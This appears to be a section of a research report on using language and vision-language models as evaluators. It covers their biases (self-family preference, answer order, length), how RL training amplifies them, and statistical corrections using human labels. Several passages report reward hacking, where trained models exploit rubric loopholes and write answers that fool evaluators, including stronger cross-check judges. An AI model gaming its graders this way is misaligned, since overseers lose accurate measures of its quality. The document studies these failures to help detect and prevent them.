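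Simpler changes to the prompt did little against preference leakage. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers with human verdicts, in which one came from a model that had learned from GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other. The gap was 18.3 points with a debiasing prompt, 18.7 with paraphrased answers and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Contextual calibration worked best, reducing the gap to 7.3 points. It estimated the bias on separate examples and adjusted GPT-4's scores to offset it.

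More reasoning did not help Pombal and colleagues' evaluators either. GPT-5's ratio on writing instructions was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort, well within the margin of error. A majority vote among five models from different families worked better. On code, it reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. Some bias remained because the five models often made the same mistakes. The members' accuracy mattered more than the number of families they came from.

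### Changing the training

Preference leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and Li and colleagues found no share small enough to be safe. Mixing in answers from humans or other models reduced leakage roughly in proportion. Leakage also depended on how students learned, with a score of 23.6% for those that imitated a teacher's answers and 5.2% for those that learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers.

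That second result may not apply to evaluators. A student that learns from a teacher's preferences picks up little of the teacher's writing style, but for an evaluator, the preferences themselves might be biased. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues found that an evaluator's training data influences its self-preference and can help reduce it, again in text models.

Mixing sources of labels is the more promising idea for a VLM evaluator. Developers could divide the labelling among teacher models from several companies and have people label the pairs on which the teachers disagree. The teachers' individual preferences would then partly cancel out, though any preference they all share would remain. Developers could also choose teachers unrelated to the models the evaluator will grade, but this is hard to guarantee because most companies do not disclose what they trained their models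 on.

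## What else distorts scores, and what happens when models are trained on them?

An evaluator that doesn't favour any particular model can still prefer whichever answer comes first, score longer answers higher even when they are no better, or give nearly every answer the same score. On a leaderboard, these faults may move a few models up or down. They can do more harm in training, because a model trained on an evaluator's scores learns to produce whatever the evaluator overrates.

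### Answer order

Researchers test for an order effect by showing the grading model each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. *Lost in Translation* did this with 15 open VLMs on its multilingual version of VL-RewardBench. The table shows how much accuracy changed between the two orders for five of those models.

| Evaluator | Average accuracy | Gap between the two orders |
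|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.2% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 68.8% | 5.6 points |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 49.5% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 61.9% | 36.4 points |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 53.6% | 55.9 points |

The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL have almost the same average accuracy, but the 4B version's accuracy is about 80% with one order and about 44% with the other.

This measure can miss a bias. An evaluator that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders if the correct answer comes first in half the pairs, so its gap is zero. On pairs of answers about charts, no evaluator had a gap above 6.2 points, but that may be because the better answers were spread more evenly between the two positions.

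Counting how often the verdict changes avoids this problem. In *PRIMEAPE*, text evaluators judging relevance picked whichever answer came first in 17.9% of pairs and whichever came second in 2.9%. Their verdicts were less consistent on relevance than on the broader question of overall quality (61.9% of pairs compared with 70.3%).

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, then average the scores or record a tie if the verdict changes. This keeps either answer from gaining by its position, but it doubles the number of judgments, and pairs whose verdicts change provide little information. Training can make verdicts more consistent, as it did for UFEval.

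Written criteria only slightly reduce the effect of image order on VLMs' judgements, unless human judgements have shaped the criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) introduced ARR, the method that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on generated images. For each pair that people have judged, a VLM writes criteria that explain their choice. A second step rejects criteria that do not lead to the same choice, and a language model merges the rest into one rubric. When VLMs compared images without a rubric, their results differed by 30.2 to 34.6 points depending on the order of the images. Criteria written without human examples reduced this gap to between 27.8 and 31.6 points, while human-guided criteria reduced it to between 8.9 and 10.3 points.

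### Length

A test for length bias has to hold quality constant or compare the evaluator with people. M-JudgeBench, from Chen and colleagues, holds quality constant across pairs of answers of different lengths, while *PRIMEAPE* compares evaluators with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 points stronger than people's and Llama 3.3 70B's was 9.9 points stronger, but Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini favoured longer answers slightly less than people did. All four evaluators judged text.

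Several evaluators can share a length bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate 2,500 answers from 25 text models, and had people rate 300 of them. The ratings covered verbosity, which here mainly meant unrequested material such as disclaimers and offers of further help. Averaged for each text model, the evaluators' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people. The evaluators seem to have treated long answers as padded. Combining evaluators or swapping the order of answers would not correct this.

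The true difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the human ratings were noisy. Their reliability was only 0.31, where 1 would mean a second set of ratings gave the same averages. Dividing 0.44 by √0.31 gives about 0.79, a rough estimate of the correlation without that noise.

Balanced training data reduces length bias but did not remove it in M-Judger. Checklists can make the bias worse, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy each item.

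### Clustered scores

Counting how often an evaluator gives each score shows whether its scores cluster. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, tended to repeat one verdict. Before evaluator training, the 7B version's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.251 on WildVision-Bench and 0.433 on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination. After Xiong and colleagues trained it on the LLaVA-Critic data, its scores spread out and the correlations rose to 0.616 and 0.748.

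The spread of scores in the training data may matter too, as Prometheus-Vision's harsh grading of captions suggested. Adding up the results of yes-or-no criteria is another way to separate answers, because ten criteria allow 11 totals.

Clustering wastes information in training, where a model learns from differences between its own attempts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a score based on how many edits would turn an answer into the correct text. An answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. To separate them, the researchers stretch the scores for each criterion within a group of attempts:

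new score = l + (u − l) × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here *s* is the original score, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the new range. If every attempt reaches a set threshold, the range is 0.5 to 1. If none exceeds it, the range is 0 to 0.5, so the best of several failures can't earn full credit. For a mixed group, the range is 0 to 1. Scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 would become 0.5, 0.75 and 1 if all three passed. But stretching the scores also enlarges any random errors in them.

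### How training magnifies a bias

Yu and colleagues point out that grading errors on a fixed set of answers only add noise, but in reinforcement learning a systematic error becomes an incentive. Even a tiny error can have a large effect because many versions of GRPO subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, which is small when the rewards are similar.

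Suppose a model writes four equally good answers of 100, 150, 200 and 250 words, and the evaluator adds 0.1 to the reward for every 100 words. The rewards differ by at most 0.15, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A bias one-tenth the size would give the same four numbers. Training makes the two longer answers more likely, so the next round starts from longer answers. Real differences in quality would reduce the effect, so the bias matters most when the answers are otherwise similar.

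*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth in a text model, Qwen2.5 7B. An evaluator checked the model's medical answers against rubrics and supplied the rewards, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two evaluators, wrongly passed 10.3% of criteria according to the panel's majority.

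Of the criteria that the evaluator newly passed during training, all three panel members rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. The stronger GPT-OSS-120B had wrongly passed 4.8% of criteria before training. When it was the evaluator, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weaker evaluator's mistakes also affected results on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model trained with that evaluator scored highest at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

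Both evaluators made much the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the cases where credit was wrongly given, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a list of kitchen repairs might pass "names the loose door and the cracked tile" when it mentions only the door. In another 35%, the evaluator credited something that the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

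### Training a VLM with LLaVA-Critic

Xiong and colleagues used LLaVA-Critic to improve LLaVA-OneVision, the model LLaVA-Critic was built from. LLaVA-OneVision generated five answers to each question about an image, and LLaVA-Critic scored them against each other in all 20 ordered pairs. An answer's total was the sum of its scores minus the sum of its opponents' scores.

The researchers kept only the best and worst answers and used them for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They did this for three rounds, each with new answers from the updated model.

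For comparison, they repeated the training with preferences from the LLaVA-RLHF reward model, which was trained on human preferences. They also had the untrained 7B model compare its own answers. The table shows four of the six tests.

| Model and source of preferences | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no preference training | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
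| 7B, its own untrained judgements | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
| 7B, human-trained reward model | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | **4.01** |
| 7B, LLaVA-Critic | **100.3** | **67.3** | **84.5** | 3.91 |
| 72B, no preference training | 93.5 | 51.7 | 81.5 | 3.61 |
| 72B, human-trained reward model | 103.2 | 65.2 | 86.2 | 3.67 |
| 72B, LLaVA-Critic | **104.4** | **70.0** | **88.5** | **3.77** |

LLaVA-Critic led to higher scores than the human-trained reward model on all six tests at 72B and on five of the six at 7B. The exception was MMHal-Bench, where LLaVA-Critic led to a score of 3.91 and the human-trained reward model led to 4.01.

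Most of the improvement came from repeatedly comparing the model's own answers and training on the best and worst, rather than from evaluator training. On WildVision-Bench, the 7B model gained 13.3 points with evaluator training and 12.6 when it judged its own answers without that training.

The tests also favour LLaVA-Critic. GPT models grade at least four of the six, including LLaVA-in-the-Wild, WildVision-Bench and MMHal-Bench, and GPT-4o labelled LLaVA-Critic's training data using the grading prompts from those four. LLaVA-OneVision was therefore trained on feedback from an imitation of GPT-4o before GPT models graded it, so its scores could rise even if people saw no improvement. The human-trained reward model lacked this advantage, which makes its lead on hallucination at 7B more notable, though it did not hold at 72B.

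In a second experiment, training on preferences from LLaVA-Critic raised LLaVA-1.5 7B from 63.4 to 73.5 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and from 20.4 to 29.2 on WildVision-Bench. Its scores changed by less than a point on MMBench (64.3 to 64.1) and MMStar (33.3 to 34.2), which have fixed answers and so do not depend on a GPT model's judgement. Training seems to have changed how the model wrote more than what it could recognise in an image.

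It also barely improved the hallucination score, which rose from 1.94 to 2.07. RLAIF-V, which judges an answer sentence by sentence, reached 3.04, but it used more than three times as many prompts and lowered the model's score on a perception test.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can supply the reward directly, usually as the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

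Here w_k is the weight of criterion *k*, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A model can raise this reward by doing better on the listed criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A model-written rubric rewards listing the companies, describing their strategies and organising the information clearly. An answer with a few lines each on Apple, Amazon and other companies can pass, because no criterion requires it to state that full coverage is impractical.

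For 400 prompts, the researchers also had GPT-4o write answers designed to satisfy a rubric while being poor in other ways. That test deliberately looked for loopholes, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that models can also learn to exploit them during ordinary training. Even with the stronger evaluator, their medical model scored better on the rubric but got worse overall. Panel members using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same kind of evaluators preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

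When the panel scored the answers on 7-point scales without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers grew much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. No people compared the two sets of answers, so these results depend on the panel's judgement.

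Fu and colleagues try to close the gaps by having a model write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with either these rubrics or rubrics from a single general prompt. On HealthBench-Hard, the model scored 32.1 with the five-role rubrics, 28.7 with the best single-prompt version and 25.6 before training. The advantage came mostly from communication quality, which scored 55.1 instead of 43.0. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 24.3 instead of 25.8.

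Other text methods change how training uses the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random set of criteria at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* also checks for exploitation every 20 steps by having a stronger evaluator from another model family grade the same answers. A growing gap between the two evaluators' scores is a warning sign of exploitation.

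This check can fail if the model learns to fool both evaluators. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with evaluators that reason before judging scored well with a stronger evaluator and on a popular benchmark, partly by writing answers that fooled other evaluators.

### Rubric rewards for images

Yu and colleagues designed their rubric rewards for VLMs to be harder to exploit. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the VLM's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model does not receive the correct value, so it cannot copy it. For other criteria, the language model judges the answer against a written reference. It never receives the image, because it might then work out the solution itself and give the VLM credit for something its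 answer never stated. The reward is zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

The researchers tested these safeguards on ordinary answers and on 1,000 answers that deserved no credit. The last three columns show how often the evaluator wrongly gave credit.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the evaluator |
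|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Evaluator receives the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers is almost the same in every row, so a standard test would not show which set-up is easiest to exploit. The safeguards help, but the evaluator still gave credit to 18% of the answers written to fool it.

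On 15 visual benchmarks, Qwen3-VL 30B averaged 73.5 before training. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data. The rubric rewards raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2, a gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points over rewarding only the final answer. For both methods, the researchers reported the saved version of the model with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all the trained scores a little too high.

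*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives partial credit for the steps towards an answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 353,000 criteria for 50,248 examples, covering faithfulness to the image, reasoning and instructions. Some criteria describe likely mistakes, and a response that makes one loses credit for its final answer and the other criteria. Where possible, training rewards only the text up to the sentence that met a criterion, so a correct reading of a chart can earn credit even if a later step is wrong.

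Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 64.93 on four general and academic tests before this training, 66.25 after training with rewards for final answers alone, and 68.04 with rubrics added. On seven tests of mathematics, charts and logic, the rubrics added only half a point, and the score on one mathematics test fell from 52.16 to 49.37. These tests grade final answers, so they do not measure whether the explanations became more faithful to the images. A larger Qwen model supplied the rewards, and it may have favored answers from its own model family.

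*Auto-Rubric as Reward* applies the idea to image generators. The generator makes two images for each prompt, and a VLM using the human-guided rubric picks the one to reinforce. Training FLUX.1-dev this way raised its score from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, which uses object-detection software to check whether an image matches its prompt. Scoring with that software avoids the circularity in LLaVA-Critic's tests. However, the main comparison is with the model before training, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the rubric rather than the VLM's ordinary preferences.

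## How many human labels are still needed, and how should they be used?

A few hundred human labels can correct the scores an evaluator gives thousands of answers, if people label a random sample of those answers. The number needed depends mainly on how closely the evaluator's scores follow human scores within each model's answers. If the two are only loosely related, the evaluator saves almost no human work.

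### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an evaluator passes 70% of a model's answers. To interpret that figure, researchers need two more numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the evaluator passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. With θ for the true pass rate and p for the reported one,

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, solving for θ gives

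θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) ≈ 0.67

200 of every 300 answers are good. The evaluator passes 180 of those and 30 of the 100 bad ones, so it passes 210 of the 300, or 70%.

The raw figure is only 3 points too high because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With the same evaluator, a model that is right 30% of the time would score 48% and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a real gap of 60 points would appear as a gap of 36.

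People have to label some answers to estimate the two error rates, and the estimates are uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In the example above, labels on 100 good and 100 bad answers would leave a margin of error of about 8 points, even with unlimited machine-graded answers. If people graded 200 random answers without the evaluator, the margin would be about 6.5 points.

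The correction beats human grading alone only when the evaluator is fairly accurate. If the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even when the true pass rate is 50%, the most favourable case. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared seven evaluators with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and none met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

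An evaluator's error rates can differ from one model to the next, for example because it favours its own family. Suppose model X comes from the evaluator's family and model Y does not:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Right answers passed, as a share of all answers | 57% | 58.5% |
| Wrong answers passed, as a share of all answers | 16% | 7% |
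| Reported score | 73% | 65.5% |

Model Y is 5 points better than model X but appears 7.5 points worse. Grading more answers would only make the wrong result look more certain. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates recovers the true scores, 60% for X and 65% for Y. Using Y's error rates for both would give X 75.7% and widen its false lead to almost 11 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with an answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the evaluator, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

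Mistral Large could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this number, so a slight error in it has a large effect when the number is small.

A single agreement figure can hide such errors. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), people checked 100 of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on whether a VLM's answer drew on the image, the accompanying text or neither. They agreed with 88, and the researchers considered the evaluator a reasonable substitute for people. But the breakdown implies that people put 13 answers in the "neither" category and the evaluator put only two of those there. Some of the answers it misjudged were very short and came from LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two early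 VLMs, so its errors probably distort those models' results the most.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a more general correction, which works for scores as well as pass rates:

estimate = average evaluator score + average of (human score − evaluator score) on the labelled answers

Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 answers an average score of 3.9 out of 5. People score a random 100 of them and give an average of 3.6, while the evaluator's average for the same 100 is 4.0. The evaluator was 0.4 too generous on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is 3.5. This method requires no assumptions about how the evaluator works, but the answers people label have to be a random sample of the full set being corrected.

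A poor evaluator can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. If human and evaluator scores are equally spread out, that happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem with a weight, λ:

estimate = average human score + λ × (average evaluator score on all answers − average evaluator score on the labelled ones)

At λ = 1, this is the original method, which gives 3.6 + (3.9 − 4.0) = 3.5. At λ = 0, the estimate is the human average of 3.6. The best λ is the slope of the straight line that predicts human scores from the evaluator's, so it shrinks towards zero as the evaluator gets worse.

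With the best weight and unlimited machine-graded answers, each human label is equivalent to 1/(1 − r²) labels used without machine grades, where r is the Pearson correlation between the human and machine scores. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.81 on explanations of traffic signs would make each label equivalent to about 2.9. The larger LLaVA-Critic's correlation of 0.39 on unfamiliar tasks would make each label equivalent to only 1.2.

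If people label n of N answers, each label counts as 1/(1 − r²(1 − n/N)) labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this formula for planning a study. The table shows what 100 human labels would be worth.

| Correlation | Unlimited machine-graded answers | 500 answers in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 118 labels | 114 labels |
| 0.63 | 167 labels | 147 labels |
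| 0.81 | 291 labels | 210 labels |
| 0.90 | 526 labels | 284 labels |

Published correlations are only a rough guide to these gains. The correlation of 0.81 comes from such a small sample that each human label could count as anything from 1.9 to 4.8 labels. Many published figures also pool answers from several models. An evaluator can get a high pooled correlation by scoring better models higher, but that doesn't help to estimate any one model's average score. For that estimate, r has to be calculated from that model's answers alone.

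Arawjo ran simulations to find out when an evaluator is worth using. The benefit became worthwhile at an r² of about 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63) and was too small to justify the effort below an r² of 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45). On LLaVA-Critic's unfamiliar tasks, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments is slightly below 0.45.

The correction is still needed when an evaluator agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated evaluators that favoured one of two equally good groups of answers, then ran ordinary significance tests on their raw scores. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement with people was "almost perfect" (a weighted kappa of 0.80 to 0.90), probably because a small bias is more likely to produce a significant result when there is little random error. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but in one case with a kappa of 0.81, false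 findings still occurred about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### The factor-of-two bound

Developers most need evaluators for their newest models, which may be better than any evaluator available. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an evaluator's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers, using it can at most halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many answers it grades.

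Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the evaluator makes ten mistakes in grading them. In the best case, the evaluator catches all ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong. The correlation between its grades and the correct grades is then 0.67, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If the evaluator instead misses five wrong answers and fails five right ones, the correlation drops to 0.44 and each human label counts as 1.25 labels.

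The proof assumes that human verdicts are simply right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased. It applies to any evaluator, including a poorly instructed crowdworker. Dorner and colleagues also tested models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations. With yes-or-no verdicts, using an evaluator cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Evaluators have improved since then, but so have the models they grade, and the bound depends on the difference between them.

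The bound does not apply when the evaluator is more accurate than the model, such as when a large VLM grades a small one. If the evaluator makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Grading can also be easier than answering, especially when the evaluator receives a reference answer. GPT-4o had a reference answer for each traffic sign and gave scores from 0 to 10, so the estimate of 2.9 labels does not contradict the proof.

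### Replacing one annotator

Instead of correcting an evaluator's average, researchers may want to use it as one of several annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether that is justified. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator, Ana for example. For each item, measure how well her label matches the other people's labels, and how well the evaluator's label does.
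2. Find the share of items on which the evaluator does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which she does at least as well as the evaluator. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the evaluator's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The researchers use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The evaluator passes if it wins against at least half of them.

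Suppose that, on 100 items, the evaluator matches the other annotators better than Ana does on 15, Ana matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the evaluator scores 80% and Ana 85%. If Ana is an expert, the allowance is 20 points, and her 5-point lead is significantly smaller than that, so the evaluator wins. If she is a crowdworker, the allowance is 10 points, and 100 items are too few to show that her lead is smaller. An evaluator that passes can therefore be slightly worse than a person but much cheaper.

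At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, though the result often depended on the criterion. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on criteria about colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The original test requires a fixed group of people to label the same items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The new test repeatedly draws items at random, takes three human labels for each, and replaces one with the evaluator's label. The evaluator passes if the replacement raises disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by significantly less than 10%.

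They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. Evaluators passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. No evaluator passed on Flickr8k-Expert, the older of the two captioning datasets used to test Pomms. Human labels there had an alpha of 0.87. The best evaluator lowered it only to 0.85, but that still meant about 15% more disagreement.

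Neither test is designed to detect whether an evaluator favours particular models, as in the example of X and Y. When an evaluator replaces one of three annotators, the other two can outvote it, but if it replaces all three, nothing offsets its biases.

### When several answers are defensible

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but sometimes more than one label is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that this can distort tests of evaluators, depending on how researchers ask people for their ratings.

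For example, suppose that either verdict is defensible for 40 of 100 answers. When people must choose one, they pass half of the 40, while a strict evaluator fails them all. The evaluator matches people on the other 60 answers, and all its verdicts are defensible, yet its agreement with people is only 80% and its pass rate is 20 points lower than theirs. A statistical correction would remove that difference as if it were an error.

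If clearer guidelines can't settle such cases, annotators can mark every verdict they would accept, and researchers can report the pass rate under both the strict and the lenient reading. If groups of people hold different views, Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately for each group, because an evaluator can pass on the whole pool while disagreeing with a minority.

If people hardly agree, their labels are a poor basis for any correction. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, because even random labels can pass their test when human agreement is below 0.1. In their data, the alpha for people's preferences was 0.12 on one set of generated images and 0.04 on generated videos.

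In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated how comprehensive legal analyses were. Their agreement (alpha) was only 0.09, partly because nearly all their ratings were high. The evaluator models agreed with one another much more, at 0.41, but their correlations with the average human rating were only 0.16 to 0.33. At a correlation of 0.33, each human label would count as 1.1 labels.

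Human labels are sometimes wrong. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had a stronger model regrade 40 proofs on which a person and a group of evaluators had disagreed, without showing it either verdict. Its grades matched the person's on 22 proofs and the evaluators' on 18. But rechecking only the disputed labels would bias the sample, because it would miss mistakes that people and evaluators share. Having a second person recheck a random selection of labels is safer.

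### A procedure

1. **Check the question.** Three people should label the same 100 or so answers without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. If their alpha is below 0.2, the criterion or the guidelines need more work. Any answers that developers use to improve the evaluator's prompt have to stay out of the later steps.

2. **Choose the items at random.** Picking disputed or interesting answers would bias the correction. When comparing models, people should label every model's answers to the same random set of questions. If the evaluator is much weaker on one kind of image, such as charts, people can label a larger share of those, as long as the analysis weights the labels to compensate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that this reduces the number of labels by at most about 13% in her examples, so a simple random sample is usually good enough.

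3. **Label every model that matters to the conclusion.** Models from the evaluator's family need their own labels, and so do models with close scores. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per model and treats 15 as the absolute minimum.

4. **Calculate how many more labels to collect.** The first step is to work out how many labels would be enough without an evaluator, n\*. For a pass rate near 67%, 200 labels give a margin of about 6.5 points and 340 give 5 points. With N machine-graded answers, Kim's variance formula implies that people need to label

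   n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n\* − r²)

For n\* = 200 and r² = 0.7, that is 65 labels with 2,000 machine-graded answers and 92 with 400. However many answers the evaluator grades, n never falls below n\*(1 − r²), which is 60 here. If an early estimate from 50 labels gives a correlation of 0.63, the true value could plausibly be from 0.43 to 0.77, so it is wise to plan for a value lower than the estimate.

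Comparing similar models takes many more labels. If two models pass 60% and 65% of the time, people would have to label about 720 separate answers from each to bring the margin of error on the gap down to 5 points. With an r of 0.81 and unlimited machine grading, about 250 labels per model would be enough. Using the same questions for both models usually reduces these numbers further.

5. **Correct each model separately and report the details.** Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight is the best default. In Fiedler's biology example, it at least put the right model ahead, although it overstated the lead. A report should give the raw and corrected scores with confidence intervals, the evaluator's exact version and prompt, the number of labels and how researchers chose the items, agreement among people, and the evaluator's error rates for each model.

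6. **Repeat the check when something changes.** A new evaluator can regrade the answers that people have already labelled, so it needs no new human work unless developers tuned it on them. A new model needs labels on its own answers, and a new kind of image or a changed criterion needs a new sample. When the evaluator supplies rewards, people should label fresh answers several times during training, because the model may learn to exploit errors that were rare at the start.
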